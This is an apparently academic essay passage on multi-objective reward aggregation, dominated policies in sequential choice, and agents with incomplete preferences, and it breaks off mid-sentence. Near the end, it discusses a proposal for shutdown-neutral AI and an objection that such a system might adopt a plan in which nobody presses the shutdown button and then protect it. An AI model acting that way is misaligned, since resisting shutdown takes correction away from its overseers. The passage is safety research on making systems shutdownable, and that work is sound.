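The choice between these assumptions looks different for objectives than for people. If no member of a society cares which of two lotteries it gets, it is hard to see for whose sake the society could prefer one. But timeliness and energy have no preferences, so an operator who prefers a certain (2, 2) to the coin flip overrides nobody. An agent with several rewards can therefore reject the Pareto condition on lotteries and lose little. Without that condition, the vNM axioms allow utility functions of almost any shape.

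Harsanyi's weights are also fixed only for a given set of utility functions, and Danan notes that they can vary arbitrarily when the individuals' preferences change. In 1994 the economist Philippe Mongin ruled this out by adding an axiom that society's ranking of two alternatives can't change unless someone's utility for one of them does. Without an axiom like this, replacing the taxi's energy objective with one for noise could change the rate at which it trades safety against timeliness.

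Danan's own results concern individuals who can't rank every pair of alternatives. He proves that a social ranking can then satisfy the Pareto condition on indifference, a version of Mongin's axiom, completeness and independence together only if it treats all alternatives as equally good. A society can keep independence by using a set of weightings and ranking one alternative above another only when it scores higher under every weighting. Or it can keep completeness by judging each alternative by the least favorable weighting in the set. For a machine, the problem would arise if "safety" was too vague to rank every pair of outcomes.

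### Matching the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. They start with an environment that supplies several rewards, and with a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns. They then ask whether a single Markov reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, could produce the same ranking. Theorem 1 shows that if any such reward exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

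$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

For rules of this kind, a scalar-reward representation therefore requires fixed weights. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't follow directly from Harsanyi's original theorem, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. Skalse and Abate allow infinitely many histories and consider only the lotteries that policies in the given environment can produce.

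The theorem doesn't require positive weights. Weights of −½ and −½ reproduce the smaller-return taxi's ranking of X, Y and Z, but they misrepresent the taxi's purpose.

In the corollaries, Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules that engineers might well want to use.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priorities | by the first objective, using later ones to break ties | any two rewards that matter rank policies identically or in exactly opposite orders |
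| Maximin | by the lowest expected return | the same objective is lowest under every policy |
| Counting targets | by how many objectives reach their target | no objective has a target that some policies reach and others miss |
| Constraint | by the second objective once the first reaches a threshold, and by the first until then | no policy rises above the threshold, every policy reaches it, or both rewards rank policies identically |

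In each of these exceptional cases, the rule has effectively stopped being multi-objective.

Mixing policies helps to explain why the rules don't fit a single reward. Under maximin, X and Y each score 0 and their even mix scores 2, but under a single reward, a mix of two equally good policies is as good as either. For targets, as the mix shifts gradually from a policy that misses a target to one that reaches it, the number of targets reached jumps at some point, whereas the expected sum of any reward changes smoothly. Strict priorities don't fit because any positive weight on the second objective lets a large gain there outweigh a tiny loss on the first, and a weight of zero leaves ties on the first unbroken.

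These results are consistent with the convexity argument, under which some weights make even a maximin agent's choice optimal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to reproduce the entire ranking of policies, while the convexity argument concerns only the top policy. Equal weights make (2, 2) optimal, as the maximin agent wants, but they give X the same score, even though maximin ranks X last.

The question would be almost trivial if a reward only had to match the best policy. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. For example, the reward can be 1 for doing what the policy would do and 0 for anything else. They require the reward to match the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the mediocre ones must be ranked correctly too. If a taxi trained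 with equal weights settled on X, its reward would indicate complete success, even though the operator who wanted balance got the worst available result. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same standard for similar reasons in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective.

In a fixed environment, a highly capable agent can be expected to find its best policy, so nobody will see how it ranks the others. This is also why weights remain useful as a search tool. According to Hayes and colleagues, if policies can randomize, a set containing a best policy for each choice of weights is enough to build the best policy for any increasing utility function. But when the environment changes and the old best policy is no longer available, the agent's new choice reveals more of its ranking, as it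 did on the taxi's busy day.

### Probabilities as weights

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a closely related result, the complete class theorem, in the 1940s. In his setting, someone must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing which of several states the world is in. Each rule has an expected loss in each state. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under technical conditions that are easily met when there are finitely many states and actions, Wald's theorem implies that every admissible rule minimizes average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

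The geometry is the same as before, with states in place of objectives and probabilities in place of weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same correspondence, treating a policy's return under each of several environment models as a separate objective. Using a weighted sum of these returns gives a multi-model problem, and using the worst return gives a robust one.

Wald's theorem doesn't determine how much safety the taxi should give up for speed, though people sometimes cite it as a coherence theorem for utilities. It assumes a single loss for each action in each state, and that number already includes any trade-offs between objectives. The theorem then shows that an admissible rule fits some set of probabilities, but like the taxi's weights, those probabilities may have to change from one problem to the next.

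### Objectives that come with different beliefs

So far, all the objectives have shared one set of predictions. They may not when a machine serves several people. Critch and Russell describe a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

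Splitting the cake evenly gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, based on their own beliefs about the color. Both therefore expect to do better than with an even split.

No robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can achieve this. Whatever the cake's color, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions, and Critch and Russell check that using the color to break the tie doesn't help.

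Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had studied this kind of conflict decades earlier. They asked when two Bayesian agents, each with its own probabilities and utility function, can agree on a compromise that respects their shared preferences and is itself Bayesian. In 1989 they found that if the agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only such compromises are the two agents' own preferences. That result assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state of the world. Their later paper, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, drops this assumption and still finds that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

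Critch and Russell's solution is to let the weights move. If the robot begins with a weight $w^j$ on person $j$, then after making the observations $o$ it should use

$$w^j \cdot \mathbb{P}^j(o)$$

where $\mathbb{P}^j(o)$ is the probability that person $j$ gave to those observations, taking the robot's own actions as given. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person. With equal starting weights, a red cake moves them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3. If both people share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's weighted sum returns.

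The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here the evidence changes whose interests count for more. Critch describes the robot as settling a bet between its owners. (Objectives with different discount rates also have relative weights that shift, although there the shift depends on time and not on evidence.)

The weights do stay fixed in one sense, because before the robot sees anything, its policy maximizes $w^1\mathbb{E}^1[U^1] + w^2\mathbb{E}^2[U^2]$, where each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. So the Polytope Lemma still holds for the policy as a whole. Critch and Russell show that the robot acts as if an unseen coin flip had determined both how the world works and whose utility function to maximize. This makes it an unusual scalar utility maximizer, because it treats a red cake as evidence that Alice's interests are the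 right ones to serve.

The same behavior would fit a robot that thinks red and green equally likely and puts nine times as much weight on Alice when the cake is red. Its choices don't determine which part of the calculation is probability and which is value. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish allow utilities to vary with the state but require them to be identifiable, which rules out this ambiguity. Their negative result is therefore compatible with Critch and Russell's positive one.

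A single machine with several rewards can avoid differing beliefs more easily than two owners can. Suppose the taxi's safety module puts the chance of rain at 90% and its timing module puts it at 10%. The taxi doesn't need to preserve this disagreement, so it can pool the modules' evidence into one forecast and use it for both objectives, which leaves no bet to settle. A robot that serves Alice and Bob has to respect their disagreement, at least if they have heard each other out and still disagree.

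## Why can Pareto-optimal choices at each step add up to a dominated policy?

The convexity argument compares whole policies, but most agents choose one action at a time. An agent that never takes a dominated action can still end up with a dominated total payoff.

### Choosing twice

Suppose the taxi makes two rides and chooses from X = (4, 0), Y = (0, 4) and Z = (1, 1) on each. The first choice doesn't change the options for the second, and the rewards add up. The taxi has no weights or other way to settle trade-offs, only a rule never to choose a dominated option. No option dominates another, so the rule allows Z on both rides, for a total of (2, 2). X followed by Y would have given (4, 4), which is twice as much of each reward.

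The obvious remedy is to look ahead and compare totals before the first ride.

| Plan | Total | Does another plan in the table dominate it? |
|---|---|---|
| X twice | (8, 0) | no |
| X and Z, in either order | (5, 1) | no |
| X and Y, in either order | (4, 4) | no |
| Y and Z, in either order | (1, 5) | no |
| Y twice | (0, 8) | no |
| Z twice | (2, 2) | yes, (4, 4) |

This isn't enough to prevent (2, 2). Z followed by X gives (5, 1), and no other deterministic plan dominates that, so Z is still an acceptable first choice. (A coin flip between "X twice" and "X, then Y" averages (6, 2), which does dominate it.) On the second ride the taxi chooses among X, Y and Z again, and Z is still undominated, so the taxi may choose it again and end up with (2, 2).

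Remembering the rewards so far does not help either. Once the taxi has collected (1, 1), it can finish with a total of (5, 1), (1, 5) or (2, 2), and none of these dominates another. Only (4, 4) dominates (2, 2), and the taxi gave up (4, 4) when it took Z first.

Z is reasonable as either the first or second choice if the other choice is X or Y. The taxi goes wrong by joining the start of one good plan to the end of another. The money pump for completeness has the same structure. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) illustrates the mistake on an 8 × 8 grid with three Pareto-optimal routes from start to goal. A traveler who switches between them can take a locally undominated step every time and still follow a dominated route overall.

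### Why a single number is safe

With a scalar reward, an agent can plan by dynamic programming, which works backward from the end. Each state $s$ gets a value $V(s)$, the highest expected return available from there:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. Suppose the taxi's reward is the sum of its two scores, so X and Y are worth 4 and Z is worth 2. X and Y tie on the second ride. To plan the first ride, the taxi needs to know only that the best option on the second ride is worth 4. It doesn't have to decide in advance whether it will take X or Y, because all best continuations are worth the same.

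Undominated continuations aren't interchangeable. A plan that depends on getting (4, 0) from the second ride fails if the taxi takes (1, 1) instead, even though both choices were acceptable.

### Space Traders

An agent that can settle every trade-off may also fail if it chooses locally. Suppose the smaller-return taxi plans backward and considers only future returns at each step. It will take Z on the second ride, as it does when it chooses only once. Its possible totals are then (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), so it takes Z on the first ride too, even though its own rule ranks (4, 4) above all three.

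That taxi could save itself by keeping track of its rewards so far. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, published an example in which even this fails, because the environment involves chance. In their task, Space Traders, an agent carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It wants the shortest average time among policies that succeed on more than 88% of trips. It has three routes in each direction:

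| Route | Outward: chance of success, average time | Return: chance of success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The best deterministic policy is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average.

An agent that chooses state by state doesn't find the best policy. At planet B, teleporting misses the 88% threshold and the direct route is faster than the indirect one, so the agent plans to return directly. That return carries a 10% risk, so at planet A only the safe indirect route keeps the whole trip above the threshold. The resulting policy succeeds 90% of the time, as the best policy does, but it takes 19.9 units, so the best policy dominates it. The threshold allows only one leg with a 10% risk, and the agent takes that risk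 on the way back, where the direct route saves about 2 units, instead of on the way out, where it would have saved 6.5.

Remembering past rewards doesn't help here because the agent earns its success point only at the end. When it reaches B, its success score is 0 whichever route it took. To choose well at B, it would have to account for how often it fails to get there, which a record of the current trip can't show.

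Learning can also blend the values of different continuations. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes "value function interference", which can lead a learner to a suboptimal policy even in a deterministic environment. This can happen when the learner breaks ties at random or keeps switching which action it ranks best. Suppose the taxi, still ranking by the worse score, can either accept Z or go to a taxi stand where only X and Y are available. X and Y tie, so it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, and its running estimate for the stand drifts toward (2, 2). It ranks that above Z's (1, 1), so it goes to the stand, where the worse score of every ride is 0.

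### Repair by fixed weights

With fixed positive weights, choosing step by step no longer leads to a dominated total, because the weights turn each reward vector into one number. Under equal weights, the taxi never takes Z, and no other plan dominates its total, whether it takes X or Y on each ride.

But the taxi then loses control over which undominated total it gets. (8, 0) and (4, 4) score the same under equal weights, and no weights make (5, 1) the best choice. In Space Traders, no weights select the best deterministic policy either. A random mixture does beat that policy on average. If the agent goes out by teleport 65% of the time and by the indirect route otherwise, and always returns by the indirect route, it succeeds on 90.25% of trips and takes an average of 13.225 units. But Vamplew and colleagues note that users may prefer a policy whose results vary less from trip to trip.

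An agent can also avoid dominated totals by keeping its objectives separate and sticking to a plan, so avoiding them does not require a fixed-weight representation.

### Repair by remembering a target

Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, stores a number for every action in every state: the estimated return from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterward. Van Moffaert and Nowé's method, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of vectors in place of each number. For each action $a$ in state $s$, it keeps the average immediate reward vector $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ and, separately, the set $ND(s,a)$ of undominated return vectors available from the next state. It combines them when it needs to:

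$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \{\, \mathbf{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in ND(s,a) \,\}$$

For the two rides, take $\gamma = 1$. Nothing follows the second ride, so the undominated vectors there are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). Adding each of them to the reward from the first ride gives these sets:

- Taking X first can lead to (8, 0), (4, 4) or (5, 1).
- Taking Y first can lead to (4, 4), (0, 8) or (1, 5).
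- Taking Z first can lead to (5, 1), (1, 5) or (2, 2).

The agent pools the three sets and drops (2, 2), because (4, 4) dominates it.

Storing the two parts separately means the agent doesn't have to work out which old vector each new one should update. If it stored only the sums, it would have to do this while vectors entered and left the next state's set as the estimates improved.

Knowing the undominated totals isn't enough, as the taxi's failed attempt at looking ahead showed. The agent also has to follow one of them. It picks a target vector at the start and looks for an action $a$ and a stored vector $\mathbf{v}$ with

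$$\mathbf{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{v} = \text{target}$$

It takes that action, and $\mathbf{v}$ becomes the new target. Suppose the taxi aims for (5, 1). It may take Z first, because Z followed by (4, 0) adds up to (5, 1). Its new target is then (4, 0), which only X provides. It could also take X first, which makes (1, 1) the new target, and then take Z. It can never take Z twice, because (2, 2) was not among the targets.

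The taxi doesn't need to remember its earlier rewards or the plans it passed up, only its target, a single vector of what it still has to collect. It is a resolute chooser because it carries out its plan on the second ride, but this resoluteness is undemanding, since a fresh evaluation wouldn't have favored any other option. The taxi also doesn't need an exchange rate between timeliness and energy. Someone still has to pick the target, though, and the method gives no reason to pick (4, 4) over (5, 1).

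Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The task has ten Pareto-optimal policies. A learner with fixed weights, run at ten evenly spaced weight settings, found only the two that reach the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the farthest, worth 124. The best version of Pareto Q-learning eventually found all ten.

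However, the sets can become very large. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) gives an example with one state, two actions that give rewards of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a discount factor of 1/2. Endless sequences of these actions produce infinitely many different returns, none of which dominates another, so the set of undominated returns is infinite. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that large problems require the agent to estimate values with a function such as a neural network, and the usual methods don't suit sets whose size differs from state to state.

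Following a target is also harder when actions have random results. The agent must then choose a continuation for each state it might land in, and these continuations may not fit into one memoryless policy, meaning a policy that looks only at the current state and the time. In 1982 Douglas White published a well-known theorem with equations for computing the undominated returns of memoryless policies, and Pareto Q-learning builds on his work. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that the equations can give wrong answers for this reason. The counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which makes 64 memoryless policies. Six of their returns are undominated, but White's equations produce 13 vectors, including (30.0, −7.8), which no memoryless policy achieves.

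Mifrani proves that White's equations are correct for policies that may depend on which states the agent has visited, so such policies can achieve the extra vectors. The equations are also correct for memoryless policies if actions have deterministic results. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, find a similar limit in tasks that never end, where picking an achievable vector separately for each starting state can give a combination that no single memoryless policy achieves.

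So the agent needs memory, which a target for each possible next state would provide. When outcomes are random, Pareto Q-learning uses a rougher rule and takes the action whose vector is closest to the target. Over repeated runs in one such task, the average return approached the target. But Vamplew and colleagues caution that existing methods of this kind don't always identify the action that fits the policy the agent chose at the start.

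Target tracking has a practical advantage over adding accumulated reward to the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) observe in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose choices depend on accumulated reward must keep receiving rewards, or estimates of them, after training. Pareto Q-learning subtracts average rewards it stored during training, so it needs no further reward signal, although it must keep its sets.

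### Repair by committing to a whole policy

The simplest repair is to choose a complete policy before starting and follow it. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, compared this with other methods on Space Traders. They trained each method in 20 runs of 20,000 trips and counted how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy. They ran the experiment with a constant learning rate, so that recent luck kept changing the agent's estimates, and again with a rate that fell gradually to zero.

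| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing state by state | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, with a penalty for failed trips | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing with the help of statistics from other trips | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Committing to a policy at the start | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A falling learning rate improved the estimates of the agent that chose state by state, but the agent still settled on the same dominated policy all 20 times. Its single success under the constant rate was therefore probably luck.

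The penalty and the statistics each stopped working after a small change to the task. When Ding and colleagues added one intermediate state to the direct outward route, the method with the penalty never found the best policy. When they swapped the travel times of the two legs, the best policy became the indirect route out and the direct route back, but the method with the statistics kept choosing the previous best policy.

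Commitment removes the local choices that cause the problem. Its six failures under the constant rate came from noisy estimates, since a lucky streak can temporarily lift a bad policy's estimate above the 88% threshold. Its main drawback is the number of policies to compare. With $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ states, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies. Space Traders has only $3^2 = 9$, but with 20 states and three actions there would be about 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-search methods, which adjust the parameters of one policy and evaluate it as a whole, without listing the alternatives. But most such methods produce policies that randomize, which is unacceptable in some applications.

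## Can an agent leave trade-offs undecided without being exploited?

A taxi that follows a target vector avoids dominated totals without deciding how much energy a unit of timeliness is worth. Its preferences are incomplete, so it has no utility function, and according to the coherence argument somebody could exploit it with the money pump for completeness. That pump works on an agent that ignores what it has already given up. An agent can escape it by remembering those earlier options, without settling any trade-off.

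### Ties and gaps

A person choosing between two envelopes with $10 in each is indifferent between them, and adding a dollar to one makes them prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, where a person may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar. Under the small-improvement test, a person who prefers neither option is indifferent if every improvement to one of them, however slight, would create a preference, and has a preference gap if some improvements would not.

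Suppose the taxi prefers (5, 0) to (4, 0) but has no preference between either of them and (0, 4). *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) calls this pattern strong incompleteness. No utility function can represent it, because treating the missing preferences as ties would give all three options the same utility, even though the taxi prefers (5, 0) to (4, 0).

An agent that has to act will pick something, so an observer can't tell from one choice whether it had a tie or a gap. To find out, the observer could let the taxi swap X for Y and then offer it (5, 0) in exchange for Y. An indifferent taxi would always accept, while a taxi with a gap might refuse.

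Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. In his earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson considers someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. This person's preferences may have a gap, or they may be complete but indeterminate, so that one career ranks at least as high as the other but there is no fact about which. He argues that the difference matters because the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may have gaps. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when a small-improvement test reveals incompleteness. They add that the pattern arguably threatens rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete. That makes sense, because an agent with complete preferences would be contradicting itself if it showed this pattern.

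### Several utility functions that must agree

In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the vNM axioms to see how much of the theorem remained. He found that, under a suitable continuity condition, there is still a utility function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the agent prefers A to B. The converse fails because the function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so the agent's preferences can't be recovered from the function alone.

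Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered a two-way result in 2004 by replacing the single function with a set of them, $\mathcal{U}$:

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

The agent strictly prefers A to B if every function in the set scores A at least as high as B and at least one scores A higher. If some functions favor A and others favor B, the agent has a gap between them. The theorem requires transitivity, independence and continuity, which here means that a preference that holds at every step of a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

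For the taxi, suppose the designers decided only that the weight on timeliness should lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on energy. Each weight in that range gives one utility function. The scores change steadily with the weight, so it is enough to check the two ends:

| Option | Score with weight 0.4 | Score with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| X = (4, 0) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Y = (0, 4) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
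| X⁻ = (3, 0) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Z = (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The taxi prefers X to X⁻ and every other option to Z. It has no preference between X and Y or between X⁻ and Y. It prefers a ride worth $(a, 0)$ to Y if $a$ is at least 6, prefers Y if $a$ is at most 2⅔, and has no preference in between. If the taxi cared only about Pareto dominance, its weights would run from 0 to 1, and no amount of timeliness would make it prefer such a ride to Y.

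This taxi satisfies independence, because mixing two options with the same third one shrinks the difference between their scores under every weight but never reverses its sign. So completeness is the only one of the first three vNM axioms it violates. Its incompleteness also differs from uncertainty about the correct weight. A taxi that assigned equal probability to every weight in the range and maximized its expected score would use the average weight, 0.5. That gives it one of Aumann's functions, which scores Y at 2 and X⁻ at 1.5 and so ranks a pair the designers left open.

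### A committee with vetoes

Before his paper with Lorell, Wentworth gave in *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) a similar representation for choices that don't involve chance. He treats the agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off. In one example, a committee is choosing a pizza, and one member wants pepperoni while the other wants mushrooms. So they will always trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, but they won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse.

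Any preferences without cycles have such a committee. Each member ranks the options, and all members agree on a pair of options exactly when the agent prefers one to the other. The smallest number of members that makes this possible is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is two in the pizza example, and it can be infinite if there are infinitely many options.

A two-member committee is enough for the taxi's preferences, with one member using weight 0.4 and the other 0.6. The 0.6 member vetoes swapping X for Y, and the 0.4 member vetoes swapping Y for X. Wentworth therefore interprets a missing preference as a preference for keeping what one has. He wants an account that also covers systems whose preferences depend on their history, such as financial markets. A market can be very hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes it, because its behavior depends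 on how earlier trades distributed wealth among the traders.

Such a committee is safe from pumps even if it never looks ahead, because every swap it accepts leaves all its members at least as well off. But it can miss gains. If somebody offers the taxi Y for X and will then offer (5, 0) for Y, both members would be better off ending with (5, 0) than keeping X, but the 0.6 member blocks the first swap. Looking ahead isn't enough to fix this, because once the taxi has Y, the 0.4 member would be worse off with (5, 0) and could veto the second swap. The members need a binding agreement, which is the idea behind the contracts Wentworth and Lorell later proposed for filling preference gaps.

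The committee doesn't determine what the taxi should do when it has no current option to keep and must choose between X and Y. Wentworth also left uncertainty aside and called extending the approach to it a wide-open problem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem does cover lotteries, but it describes only the agent's preferences, not how the agent should act on them.

### The pump for completeness

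An agent without a veto can pick either option when it has a gap. Suppose the taxi is such an agent and a dispatcher has given it job X. He offers to swap X for Y, and the taxi agrees, since it doesn't prefer X to Y. He then offers to swap Y for X⁻, and the taxi agrees again, since it doesn't prefer Y to X⁻. It now has X⁻, at (3, 0), when it could have kept X, at (4, 0), which is better on timeliness and no worse on energy.

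The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of pump in 1997. In the pump against cyclic preferences, the job candidate preferred each contract to the one before, and so had a reason to accept every swap. The taxi has no reason to accept either of its swaps, and could refuse one or both without going against any preference. Decision theorists call such a pump non-forcing, because the agent's preferences allow the loss without requiring it.

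A non-forcing pump is still a problem, because a designer who knows only that the taxi may lose something for nothing will want to add a rule that prevents it. But the coherence argument works only if any such rule would complete the taxi's preferences.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to that option. The taxi may still swap X for Y, but it has then turned down X. When the dispatcher offers X⁻, the taxi refuses because X⁻ is worse than X, and it finishes with Y. If it had refused the first swap, it would have finished with X, so it can't finish with X⁻ either way.

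The rule doesn't require the taxi to prefer Y to X⁻. If the taxi had started the day with Y and had never had X, it could have accepted X⁻. The rule also doesn't require it to prefer Y to X, because it could have kept X. The rule only excludes trading X for Y and then Y for X⁻, and it doesn't change the gap between X and Y or the gap between Y and X⁻.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and moved on to a choice between B and C. It would not have moved on if both were worse than A. Now suppose the rule excludes B for being worse than A, and the agent has to take C although it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options are then worse than A, so the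 agent would not have turned A down.

An agent can sometimes avoid exploitation without foresight. Suppose the dispatcher offers one swap at a time, without warning, and the taxi can always keep what it has. If the taxi accepts every swap it strictly prefers and uses Thornley's rule for the rest, it never has anything worse than an option it has turned down. This is true at the start, when it has turned down nothing. Suppose it is true now, and the dispatcher offers something better than the current job. If that offer were worse than an option the taxi turned down earlier, the current job would be worse than that option too, which contradicts the assumption. So the rule never blocks an improvement, and the taxi never ends up with something worse than an option it turned down. An agent with gaps is therefore as safe from unexpected swaps as one with a utility function, provided that its strict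 preferences are transitive and it remembers what it has turned down.

The taxi does need foresight if it can lose what it has. Suppose it swaps X for Y, the passenger for Y cancels, and only X⁻ and Z are left. Both are worse than X, so the rule forbids both.

### Planning with gaps

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) treats the question more generally, comparing whole plans and allowing for chance. A plan specifies a choice for every contingency, so a plan to take Y can include what to do if the passenger cancels.

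Petersen starts from the philosopher Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The paper argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, not completeness or transitivity. Suzumura consistency means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the agent doesn't strictly prefer the last option to the first. The paper also proposes a choice rule, Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated. Suppose P is better than Q, and R is exactly as good as Q, but the agent can't compare P with R. A rule with only the first step would allow R. Strong Maximality eliminates R because it is exactly as good as Q, which is worse than P.

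Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable now and breaks the tie by picking one that no other plan beat earlier. After the taxi swaps X for Y, both "keep Y" and "take X⁻" are acceptable. But at the start, "keep X" beat every plan that ended in X⁻, so the taxi keeps Y. Like Thornley's rule, the tie-breaker applies only where the agent's current preferences leave the choice open.

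He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he tests this separately for several ways of choosing over time.

- A myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is safe from pumps that force a loss, at least when no chance is involved. It may still fall into non-forcing ones.
- A naive planner picks its favorite plan from wherever it stands and reconsiders at every step. If it uses Petersen's rule, it is invulnerable when outcomes are certain. It also stays consistent over time under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A prize that a forecaster sets by predicting the agent's later choice would break this condition.
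- A planner that uses backward induction doesn't need that condition. When several later choices are acceptable, it works out a separate solution for each and picks the one that looks best from the start. Strong Maximality alone isn't enough here, but Petersen's rule is.
- For a resolute agent the result is immediate, because it carries out a plan that nothing beat when it chose.

These proofs assume a finite decision tree, fixed preferences, and exact probabilities. They don't rule out losses caused by ignorance, but complete preferences wouldn't prevent those losses either. For example, a taxi that drives off without knowing about a better job loses that job whether or not it has a utility function.

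So the first premise of the coherence argument does not hold for the completeness axiom. An agent with gaps in its preferences can foresee its choices and avoid every dominated plan without acting against a preference.

### Do the gaps close over time?

The taxi's past choices restrict its later ones, so after enough of them it might behave just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the structure of its decisions in advance. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was free to walk either way and still can't compare hay with water. This part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

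He does prove results for an agent that discovers unforeseen choices. If those choices contain only outcomes it already knew about, all its original options stay open. New outcomes can cause some trammelling. Suppose the taxi took Y over X, believing this was its last choice, and now learns it can exchange Y for X⁻. It has to keep Y, even though it can't compare Y and X⁻.

Petersen puts a limit on this effect. He divides the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but not outcomes from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, at least one outcome in each class stays open to it. For example, someone who could rank all paintings and all holidays, but never a painting against a holiday, would always be free to pick either the best painting or the best holiday.

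This limit doesn't apply to most multi-objective agents. It assumes that comparability is transitive, but the taxi can compare X with Z and Z with Y but not X with Y. Two options that involve a trade-off will usually both beat some third option that is bad at everything, so they can't belong to separate classes. Another of Petersen's results does apply to the taxi. If its strict preferences are transitive and no chance is involved, it can still choose any of the options that it can't compare with each other and that no other outcome beats.

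In the discussion below the paper, Wentworth objects that Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that favor this plan. Petersen wrote in support of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that neither resist nor seek being shut down because they have preference gaps between futures that differ in when they shut down. Wentworth's worry is that such a system could arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button and then act to protect the plan, in which case the preference gaps would not have kept it from resisting shutdown.

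Petersen replies that the pick doesn't reveal a preference, because the same agent, offered the same options again, might pick differently. Suppose the taxi faces three unrelated choices. Between X⁻ and Y it takes X⁻. Between X and Y it takes Y. Between X and X⁻ it takes X, as it always would. A utility function would have to satisfy

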